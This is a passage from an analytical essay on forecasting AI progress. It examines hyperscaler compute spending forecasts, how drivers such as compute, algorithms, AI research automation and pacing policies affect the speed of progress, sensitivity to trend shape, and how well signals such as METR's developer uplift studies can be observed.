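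The revenue ranges caught 58% of outcomes. As a rough correction, ranges with that hit rate need to be about 1.6 times as wide to catch 80%. This assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, which is optimistic given how many forecasts were too low. The correction also rests on very few questions, all from a period of unusually fast progress. A forecasting record for the particular driver is better evidence where one exists.

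### Is computing power already settled?

Past forecasts of spending on computing power can be compared with actual spending. The appliedAI Institute treats compute as a baseline condition because data centres take two to four years to build. If past decisions settle how much compute will be available, those forecasts should have been fairly accurate.

In early 2025, Charles Fitzgerald's blog Platformonomics (2025) reported that Google planned $75 billion of capital spending that year and Meta planned $60–65 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Investors cool on cloud but CEOs double down* (2025) put the combined plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $300 billion. The four companies spent $416 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, though that total includes leased equipment, which the earlier one may not. For 2026, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX*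 (2026) puts their combined plans at $640 billion or more in January and $720–740 billion in October.

Stock analysts look further ahead, and their consensus forecast for 2026 spending has risen sharply. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* puts it at about $518 billion, 65% higher than at the start of 2025, which implies a starting figure of about $314 billion. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that it reached $667 billion in early 2026, after rising by $127 billion in a single round of company results. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now puts it at $777 billion.

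| Forecast of spending | Early figure | Actual or latest figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's plan for 2025, early 2025 | $75 billion | $91.5 billion | 1.2 |
| Meta's plan for 2025, early 2025 | $60–65 billion | $72.2 billion | 1.2 |
| Four companies' plans for 2026, January 2026 | $640 billion | $720–740 billion | 1.1 |
| Analysts on 2026, start of 2026 | $540 billion | $777 billion | 1.4 |
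| Analysts on 2026, start of 2025 | $314 billion | $777 billion | 2.5 |

The analysts' ratios are rough, since their totals don't all cover the same companies. Still, a forecast would be unlikely to be off by a factor of 2.5 after two years if the spending had already been settled. Spending by individual companies can be even harder to predict. Analysts' estimate of Alphabet's spending in fiscal 2027 has risen from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*.

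All the errors in the table are in the same direction, but the table covers only boom years. In Vanguard's figures, spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. There are also signs of the opposite error in late 2026, with forecasts too high. Luo (2026) reported in China's *National Business Daily* that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, when analysts had expected $55.8 billion, and that Microsoft spent $39.4 billion instead of $45.9 billion.

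#### From spending to compute

Spending is much less predictable than the compute it pays for, which helps the appliedAI Institute's case. The compute running at the end of 2027 will include most of what the companies bought from 2024 to 2026, so an unexpected change in one year's spending will change the total by a much smaller percentage.

A forecaster could work this out from ranges for the four companies' yearly spending. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Past forecasts were too low, so $1.1 trillion is a reasonable median. If analysts are off by as much as in their latest one-year forecast, spending would reach $1.4 trillion, which can serve as the 90th percentile. The 10th percentile could be $0.9 trillion, well above spending in 2026. Amazon and Google have promised large increases, and Google has $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its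 2026 spending.

The ranges for later years have to be much wider. Vanguard's consensus barely grows after 2027, at $1.2 trillion in 2028 and $1.1 trillion in 2029. The Goldman Sachs Global Institute's *Tracking Trillions* (2026) gives $1.39 trillion for 2029, counting AI investment more broadly. Neither figure allows for another error like the one in the last two-year forecast. Spending could fall below its 2026 level if lenders or shareholders lose patience. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left from their operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion within a year.

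The table below adds these illustrative ranges to the roughly $1.4 trillion that the companies will have spent from 2024 to 2026. It assumes that spending stays at the same end of the ranges, low or high, every year.

| | Spending that year: 10th, 50th, 90th percentile | Total since the start of 2024: low, middle, high | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (2027) | $0.9, 1.1, 1.4 trillion | $2.3, 2.5, 2.8 trillion | 1.2 |
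| 24 months (2028) | $0.8, 1.4, 2.2 trillion | $3.1, 3.9, 5.0 trillion | 1.6 |
| 36 months (2029) | $0.6, 1.5, 3.0 trillion | $3.7, 5.4, 8.0 trillion | 2.2 |

Bogaart and colleagues reported that new capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 1.2 equals two or three months of growth, 1.6 about six months, and 2.2 about ten. These figures are probably a little low for the later years, because newer chips do more per dollar, which gives recent spending more weight.

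#### Delays and shortages

A company can't use the chips it has bought until it has a building and electricity for them. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. That is only 3% of its spending, but larger delays may be coming. The energy research firm BNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest data centre projects announced in the United States, totalling 87 gigawatts, came from companies that had never built one. Goldman Sachs puts the power demand of all American data centres at 31 gigawatts in 2025, rising to 41 in 2026 and 66 in 2027. It expects their share of peak summer demand to double between 2025 and 2027, which would tighten the power market considerably. The research firm Gartner expects the grid to fall short of what planned data centres need by 2030.

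Chip factories also take years to build, as the appliedAI Institute points out, and a handful of companies make nearly all the memory that AI chips need. A shortage of either can raise prices, so companies may spend more than planned and still receive fewer chips. Some of the upward revisions in spending may therefore not buy any extra compute. Not all of the money is for AI, as Goldman Sachs notes, and Amazon's total includes warehouses.

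Compute supply can fall below a forecast faster than it can rise above one. A late transformer can delay a data centre by months, but nobody can build an unplanned power station or chip factory within a year. Fitzgerald observes that even Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's success to speed up its building substantially. The range for compute over the next 12 months should therefore extend further below the median than above it, even though past spending forecasts were too low.

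#### How companies divide their compute

A company can reassign its existing chips within days, but it can't double its data centres in a month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's total compute is certain to double over the next year, and that it currently uses 60% for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If customer demand cuts the research and training share to 40%, research and training compute grows by only a third. If the share rises to 70%, it grows 2.3-fold. These outcomes differ by a factor of 1.75, which is more than the uncertainty about total compute at 24 months.

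There is little public information about how AI developers divide their compute. For data centres in general, the property consultancy JLL expects in its *Data Center Outlook* that serving users could overtake training as the main AI workload in 2027. Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* reports a similar shift in investment. However, efficiency gains could reduce the compute needed to serve users. Fitzgerald reports that Meta expects its Muse agent to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would free a lot of chips unless cheaper agents attracted many more users.

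#### Twelve, 24 and 36 months

Total compute is close to settled at 12 months, so the appliedAI Institute is right to put it in the baseline. A large factor isn't necessarily an uncertain one. A trillion dollars of spending is important, but if the installed total varies by only a tenth either way, it can't explain much of the difference between forecasts for 2027. The division of compute gets less attention but is more uncertain over the same period, so it passes the test.

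At 24 months, total compute is only partly uncertain. A data centre that opens in December 2028 needs to be under way already, even on the institute's shortest building time of two years. But companies can still decide how many chips to put in it, and servers and networking equipment account for about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure. Delays will also have had time to add up. Total compute stays on the list for now because it is uncertain by about six months' growth, though the range is much narrower for buildings than for the chips inside them.

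At 36 months total compute is uncertain, and the institute's argument no longer works. A project that a company approves at the end of 2027 could open at the end of 2029, so a year of decisions that nobody has yet made could affect the result. Forecasts of total capacity are similar, but they may all be too low. The expert panel's median for very large data centres worldwide is 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the superforecasters' is 86, and the International Energy Agency's range is 62 to 108, while Goldman Sachs expects American data centres of all sizes to need 66 gigawatts as early as 2027.

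The opposite mistake is to treat a trend as settled because it has been smooth. Chalfin and Pugh (2026) report in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* that spending by the five largest cloud companies was on course for a third consecutive year of growth above 60%. Sustaining that rate requires a larger increase in spending each year. For the four companies Fitzgerald follows, another 60% in 2027 would add about $440 billion to their 2026 spending, which is more than they spent in all of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the growth of training compute to slow. Whether it does depends on revenue, lenders and power supplies over the next three years, so a 36-month range should include both a slump and continued rapid growth.

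## Testing whether a driver changes the speed of progress

Total computing power in operation at the end of a 36-month forecast could be twice as high in one plausible future as in another. That range matters to a forecaster only if it would change how fast AI improves. A driver's leverage is how much the outcome measure would change within the forecast window if that driver alone moved by a stated amount.

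Nobody can check a claim about a driver's leverage unless it states an amount. "Research compute matters a lot" fits almost any future, but people can dispute "doubling research compute today would add four points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by the end of 2027." The estimate should also cover the effect of one driver alone, because drivers tend to move together. A company with rising revenue usually buys more chips and hires more researchers at the same time, and the forecaster needs to know what each of these does by itself.

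How soon a driver takes effect can matter as much as how large its effect is. Suppose a change adds 5 points a year to the growth of the ECI once it takes effect. If it takes effect after three months, the index will be about 4 points higher than otherwise at 12 months and 14 points higher at 36. If it takes two years, as a new data centre might, the index will be no higher at 12 or 24 months and only 5 points higher at 36. A driver can therefore fail the test for a one-year forecast but pass it for a three-year one.

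### Setting a factor by hand

Forecasters can rule out many candidate drivers by asking whether progress would change if someone changed that factor and nothing else. A barometer's needle, for example, is a good guide to the weather, but turning it to "rain" doesn't make it rain.

| Factor | Setting it by hand | Would progress change? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Leaking the answers into the training data | No. Scores are a symptom of progress |
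| Share of code written by AI | Ordering staff to let AI write all of it | Not necessarily. The share is a signal |
| Job losses from AI | Banning layoffs | Hardly. Job losses are a consequence |
| Revenue | Giving an AI company $10 billion | Yes, once the company has spent it on chips or staff |
| Compute for experiments | Moving chips from customers to researchers | Yes, probably within months |

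Revenue passes the test, but mostly through its effect on compute. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue pays for compute. If a forecaster already tracks compute and holds it fixed, extra revenue has little further effect on progress. Adding the full effects of both would count the same chips twice.

Some candidate drivers only restate the outcome. If "breakthrough" means a discovery that makes scores jump, breakthroughs speed up progress by definition, and the forecaster learns nothing by listing them. "Algorithmic progress" has a milder version of this problem. Researchers usually measure it as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so faster algorithmic progress means that capability grew faster than the growth in compute can explain. People can't set that rate directly, but they can hire researchers,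 give them more chips for experiments or adopt a particular training method, and those are the factors to list.

### Compute and algorithms

The simplest way to divide past progress between compute and algorithms is to compare their growth rates. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and Hobbs and colleagues put the gain from algorithms at 2.8-fold. Because the two multiply, we compare their logarithms, which puts compute's share of the growth in effective compute at 57%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the algorithmic gain at 3.5-fold a year, which would lower compute's share to 53%. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and also found that compute had contributed more than algorithms.

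The split is less solid than this agreement suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the same years. Using experiments on small models and other published research, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. Because the transformer would have helped much less without the growth in compute, the credit can't be cleanly divided between algorithms and compute.

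A share of past progress isn't the same as leverage anyway. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of compute would probably slow algorithms as well. Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency improves at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, E, and on how much researchers have already discovered:

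dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute, and that the relation between effective compute and the time horizon stays the same as in 2019–2025. Under these assumptions, the time horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth also halves the time horizon's growth.

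The effect is smaller if algorithms depend less on compute. The table below starts with fourfold growth in compute and 3.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, then halves the growth rate of compute.

| How algorithms respond | Fall in the growth rate of effective compute |
|---|---|
| They keep improving as fast as before | 26% |
| They slow down partly, because research depends equally on compute and on labour, and labour keeps growing as before | 38% |
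| They slow down in proportion to compute | 50% |

So compute substantially affects the speed of progress under any of these assumptions, but the forecaster can't say by how much without a view on what limits research. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves out both human and AI labour. They point out that this excludes a software-only singularity, in which progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software without needing more chips. Their model is therefore a poor guide to a future in which automated researchers compensate for scarce compute.

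To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms were the same and the compute differed, which comes fairly close to setting compute by hand. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The trend levelled off somewhat at the high end, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive. The experiment also can't show how compute affects the discovery of new algorithms, because the algorithms didn't change within each family.

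Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the model predicts that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI that completes them 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than the trend implies. But OpenAI's projected compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028, when growth slows. Most of the delay would therefore come too late to affect a forecast made in December 2026 for the end of 2027, and a forecast for the end of 2029 would include only the beginning of it.

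Good arguments for a driver's leverage can also be wrong. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) reviews earlier reasons to expect very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs, which might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by August. The companies did expand both, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. That gap is about eight months of progress at the 135-day doubling time Greenblatt gives for 2025. Progress was still perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, so the drivers may have helped, though much less than the argument suggested.

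### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a ten-day research cycle includes four days of coding and six days of other work, such as choosing an experiment, waiting for it to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding four times as fast, coding takes one day and the whole cycle takes seven, so research runs 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast, a formula known as Amdahl's law. In the example this is 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 1.43. Even if coding took no time at all, the other six days would remain, and research would run only 1.67 times as fast. To go beyond that, AI has to help with other stages. If choosing and interpreting experiments took three of those six days, and AI made these stages and coding four times as fast, research would run 2.1 times as fast.

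The formula treats the stages as fixed, but in practice people change how they work. When code is easy to produce, a researcher can write a tool that catches mistakes before a long experiment starts. This saves waiting time as well as coding time, which makes the true speed-up larger than the formula implies. People also write code they would not have bothered with before, and much of it may add little to the research, so the true speed-up is smaller than the volume of code suggests.

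Faster research, in turn, speeds up only part of the growth in effective compute. It improves algorithms sooner, but about half of the growth comes from larger training runs, which faster research doesn't enlarge. If algorithms improve 1.43 times as fast and training compute grows as before, effective compute grows about 1.2 times as fast. If the ECI follows effective compute and would otherwise rise by 15 points a year, it would rise by 18, so a fourfold improvement in coding would add 3 points over a year.

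The calculation also works in reverse. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times after several months at the faster pace, which is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report.

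Cotra's assumption and the bottleneck formula have quite different consequences at high speeds. Under the bottleneck formula, if AI can't speed up some part of the research cycle, and that part takes more than a third of the time, research can't run three times as fast, however much AI speeds up the rest. Cotra's square root implies that enough labour can always make up for limited compute. Researchers with excellent AI might learn to run fewer and smaller experiments, which would favour Cotra's assumption, but some questions about large models may need large experiments.

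#### How much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI

METR's study of Anthropic, which put recent progress at about twice the earlier pace, is the most direct evidence so far of this driver's effect on the speed of progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. The overall speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

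Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80% figure. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since otherwise their ideas wait to be tested. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. Tadepalli is referring to the compute that researchers use for experiments, so this doesn't contradict METR's point about training compute.

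Tadepalli can be right only if compute for research has grown faster than it did before, and spending figures don't show whether it has. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. But that total presumably includes chips that serve customers, and steady fourfold annual growth would also have contributed to the earlier pace of progress.

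Even if Tadepalli's estimate is correct, AI may have caused some of the extra compute by making it worthwhile to give researchers more chips. The full effect of automation would include that compute, but leverage as defined here excludes it, because leverage is the effect of changing one driver while holding the others fixed. A forecaster who lists compute for experiments separately should use the smaller share for AI, to avoid counting the same speed-up twice.

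### The feedback argument

Cotra argues that feedback between better AI and faster research could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. If it does compound that quickly, the leverage of research automation would be far greater than the 3 ECI points in the coding example, which ignores feedback.

The loop accelerates if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed to find the next one. As an invented example, suppose the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, and each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next one will take 75% as long (1.5/2). The doublings will take 6 months, then 4.5, then 3.4, and infinitely many would fit into 24 months, though in reality some other limit would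 intervene. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next one will take 25% longer (1.5/1.2). Only three doublings will then fit into 24 months, and progress will slow down despite the feedback.

Sceptics mostly argue that the real loop is closer to the slower version. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, Convergence Analysis' review of the debate about AI that would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, reports their objections that researchers will use up the easy improvements and run into growing bottlenecks, and that there are limits on how large or fast each step of improvement can be. For instance, a better training method improves the best model only after a company has trained a model with it, and a large training run takes months. *Pathways* adds that automated research would probably level off without continued investment and supplies from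 the wider economy.

Supporters reply that AI could transform society by 2035 even if automated research never sets off exponential growth. That is reasonable for 2035, but it doesn't help much with a forecast for 2028, where the forecaster wants to know whether progress will be steady or accelerate.

The evidence from Anthropic favours the supporters, although it covers a short period. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But a bottleneck can be invisible until research runs into it, and what METR observed at twice the old pace may not hold at five times. Cotra's calculation also gives reason for caution, because the human workforce grows at about its old rate while the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than before.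 AI's help therefore has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed.

AI research automation has enough leverage to stay on the list of drivers if there is a fair chance that the feedback loop accelerates within the forecast window, even though the sceptics may be right. The forecaster should record its leverage as a range, with the estimate from the bottleneck formula near the bottom and the estimate assuming strong feedback at the top.

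### Policy and pauses

Laws and pauses change the speed of progress only if they interrupt something that progress depends on. A test came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the government then restricted OpenAI's best models too. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

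The withdrawal mattered immediately for forecasts of the best public model, but it probably mattered very little for forecasts of the best model in existence, because taking a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from training the next one. The record ECI score rose from 161 in mid-August to 174 in November, so the withdrawal didn't obviously slow progress, although nobody knows how high the score would have been without it. A long ban on selling the best models would be more likely to slow progress, because it would reduce the revenue that pays for later chips.

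In November, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

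| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

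The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and the training run can presumably use whatever the researchers find in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's 2 to 3 days, but it would have to be ten times the model's estimate to reach a month. A forecaster who relied on the announcement's headline might have moved every date by six weeks.

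The waiting periods matter more, although each is shorter or not much longer, because they apply repeatedly. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models remain before a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same AI Futures Project model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The modelled delay from 14-day waits is less than 84 days because researchers carry on during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

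These estimates all come from one model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid automation. Lifland calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. If AI is contributing less to research than the model implies, keeping a new AI system from researchers for two months will slow progress less than estimated.

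"Policy" is too broad to have a single leverage, because withdrawing products for three weeks, delaying one training run and stopping all AI research differ enormously in their effects. A halt to all research would have more leverage than anything else on the list if governments enforced it worldwide. The forecaster should identify the specific actions that seem possible within the window and estimate the leverage of each one separately. If the forecast already assumes no deliberate slowdown, the forecaster should leave all of these actions out.

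### Leverage hidden in the shape of the trend

Every estimate of leverage compares two forecasts, one with the driver changed and one without, and both depend on the shape of the trend. If the doubling time is constant, the time horizon grows exponentially. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, and small differences in the assumptions soon produce enormous differences in the forecasts.

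The table below starts from METR's doubling time of 131 days and shows how many times longer the time horizon would become. The second row makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. The third row keeps the trend exponential but halves the growth rate of compute, assuming this has the full effect that Whitfill and colleagues predict, without delay.

| Assumption | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
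|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 6.9 times | 48 times | 330 times |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 8.6 times | 210 times | 146,000 times |
| Constant doubling time, compute growth halved | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 18 times |

At 12 months, the shape of the curve changes the forecast by a factor of about 1.2, while the compute slowdown changes it by a factor of 2.6. By 36 months, the slowdown changes it by a factor of 18 and the shape by a factor of more than 400. At that horizon, an assumption that a forecaster may have made just by choosing which curve to fit affects the forecast more than a severe shock to one of the most important drivers.

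The 10% is invented but not extreme. Greenblatt's doubling times, about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, fit a pattern in which each doubling is roughly 13% shorter than the last. They also fit a single change of pace followed by a new constant rate. A forecaster who mistakes a one-off change for continuing acceleration will be badly wrong by the third year. Fithian's finding that equal steps on the time scale aren't equal steps in ability makes the trend even harder to interpret.

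Even when the shape of the trend is fixed, revising an estimated parameter can change a forecast more than most events do. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland, partly because METR had updated its measurements. Going from a time horizon of 1.5 hours to three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings. On a plain exponential trend, that takes 5.5 years with the old doubling time and 4 years with Kokotajlo's new one. This 18-month difference is several times the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day waiting period.

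The group's November dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher show the same sensitivity, differing by more than a year between methods that started from much the same evidence. One method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up research for each additional ECI point, gave December 2027 if Lifland and colleagues trusted Anthropic's self-reported figures, and July 2027, five months sooner, if they assumed there had been no meaningful automation a year earlier.

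The shape of the trend is an uncertain fact about how progress works. It isn't a driver, because nobody can set it directly, so forecasters have to allow for it separately by calculating each driver's leverage on at least two plausible shapes. Feedback from automating AI research is one of the main reasons to expect doubling times to shrink, so a forecaster who bends the trend upwards for that reason and then adds automation as a driver has counted it twice.

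It will take a long time to tell from new data which shape is right, because the two curves in the table differ by a factor of only about 1.2 after a year, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of more than 12.

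## Testing whether a driver can be observed in time

News about a driver can arrive too late to be useful. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up in October 2025, but it didn't publish this finding until November 5, 2026. By then, more than a third of the period covered by a 36-month forecast made in October 2025 had passed.

An earlier hint came in April 2026, when Anthropic published a system card, the technical and safety documentation that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that its models' scores had begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the change is assumed to have started. But it attributed the acceleration to human research, so readers who trusted that explanation had no reason to raise their estimates of AI research automation.

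### What makes a signal usable

A good signal measures the driver itself, not something that often accompanies it. Its likely error is known, and it arrives early enough to use. Its definition stays fixed, so a forecaster can compare this year's figure with last year's. The people it describes can't easily influence it.

The faster a driver takes effect, the sooner forecasters need to observe it. If a report says a data centre will open in a year, it still gives nine months' warning when it is three months old. But if a company moves chips from customers to researchers, progress could speed up within months, and a six-month-old report of the move might describe a change whose effects already show in the scores.

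Economists have been grading signals this way for decades. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, reviewed 122 economic series to find which were most useful for forecasting American recessions and recoveries. They gave each series up to 100 points on six criteria. The table shows their scores for new orders to makers of durable goods, such as machinery and cars.

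| Criterion | What it asks | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | Does the series measure something with a key role in business cycles? | 20% | 75 |
| Statistical adequacy | Do the figures come from a sound, well-documented survey? | 20% | 72 |
| Conformity | Has the series risen in past expansions and fallen in past recessions? | 20% | 88 |
| Timing | Does it turn consistently before, with or after the economy? | 20% | 84 |
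| Currency | How soon do the figures appear? | 10% | 80 |
| Smoothness | Does a change of direction usually mean something? | 10% | 60 |

The weighted average of 78 is high, since the average series scored 62 and only four reached 80. Even so, new orders got no points for error measurement, because the agency that compiled them hadn't published a measure of error. None of the series came with an estimate of its total error.

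Moore and Shiskin suggested that an early figure is accurate enough to use if later revisions are smaller, on average, than the underlying monthly change. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would probably not meet that standard. It rises 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, while two published scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by three points. The index can show a change of pace over a year, but hardly over a month or two. Averaging several readings would reduce the noise but delay the detection of any change. Moore and Shiskin describe this as a conflict between smoothness and currency.

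Conformity and timing make up 40% of the score, and both require a long history. The record for new orders covered nine expansions and nine recessions, whereas AI forecasters have seen perhaps two clear changes of pace, in 2024 and 2025. Moore and Shiskin show how such a short record can mislead. Unemployment among married men had started to rise an average of 15 months before the economy peaked, but that average came from only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The much longer record for all workers suggested that the typical lead was about four months. A forecaster who notices that some AI signal moved six months before progress sped up in 2025 has even less evidence, only one case, and needs a good explanation of why the signal should come first.

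### Data centres are visible and training methods are not

The physical drivers are the easiest to observe. Satellites photograph a large data centre throughout its construction, and Epoch AI uses these images, along with permits and company statements, to estimate how much power the largest sites can use. Cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a company can't easily hide rows of cooling units. Satellite images therefore have most of the qualities of a good signal, but they show how many chips a site could support, not how many it contains or what those chips are doing.

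Company spending is also fairly easy to follow. Listed companies publish their accounts within weeks of the end of each quarter and face legal penalties for false figures. The accounting definitions change slowly.

Data centres are easy to observe because they take a long time to build, but this also makes next year's capacity less uncertain, so tracking construction improves a forecast less. The division of compute between research and customers is more uncertain over 12 months, but satellite images would not show it changing.

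Unpublished training methods are harder still to observe. According to the Mythos system card, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that had improved the model and confirmed that AI had contributed little to their work. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the details were commercially sensitive. Outsiders could tell that capability had risen faster, but not which methods were responsible.

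This secrecy also makes AI research automation harder to measure. Faster progress could come from better training methods or from more help from AI, and someone who can't observe the effect of the training methods can't subtract it to work out AI's contribution. METR had far more access than the public, but its figure of about 80% for AI's share of the acceleration was still a guess.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

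Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a stated kind of work, is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing how fast the same people would work without AI. An experiment can estimate this on a small scale. METR (2026) began one in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

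Ten of the developers had taken part in METR's earlier experiment, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. This time their tasks took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast (1/0.82). The 47 new recruits' tasks took 4% less time, which makes them about 1.04 times as fast. Both results are compatible with no speed-up, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

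METR thinks these estimates are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the drop in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, and including such tasks would have raised the estimate. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

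*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing people and tasks. Even with assumptions that lean towards a large effect, it estimates a speed-up of only about 20%. But it infers the missing effects from data on the people who stayed, so it would miss much larger gains among those who refused.

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who know the earlier results best, gave the lowest answers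 of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

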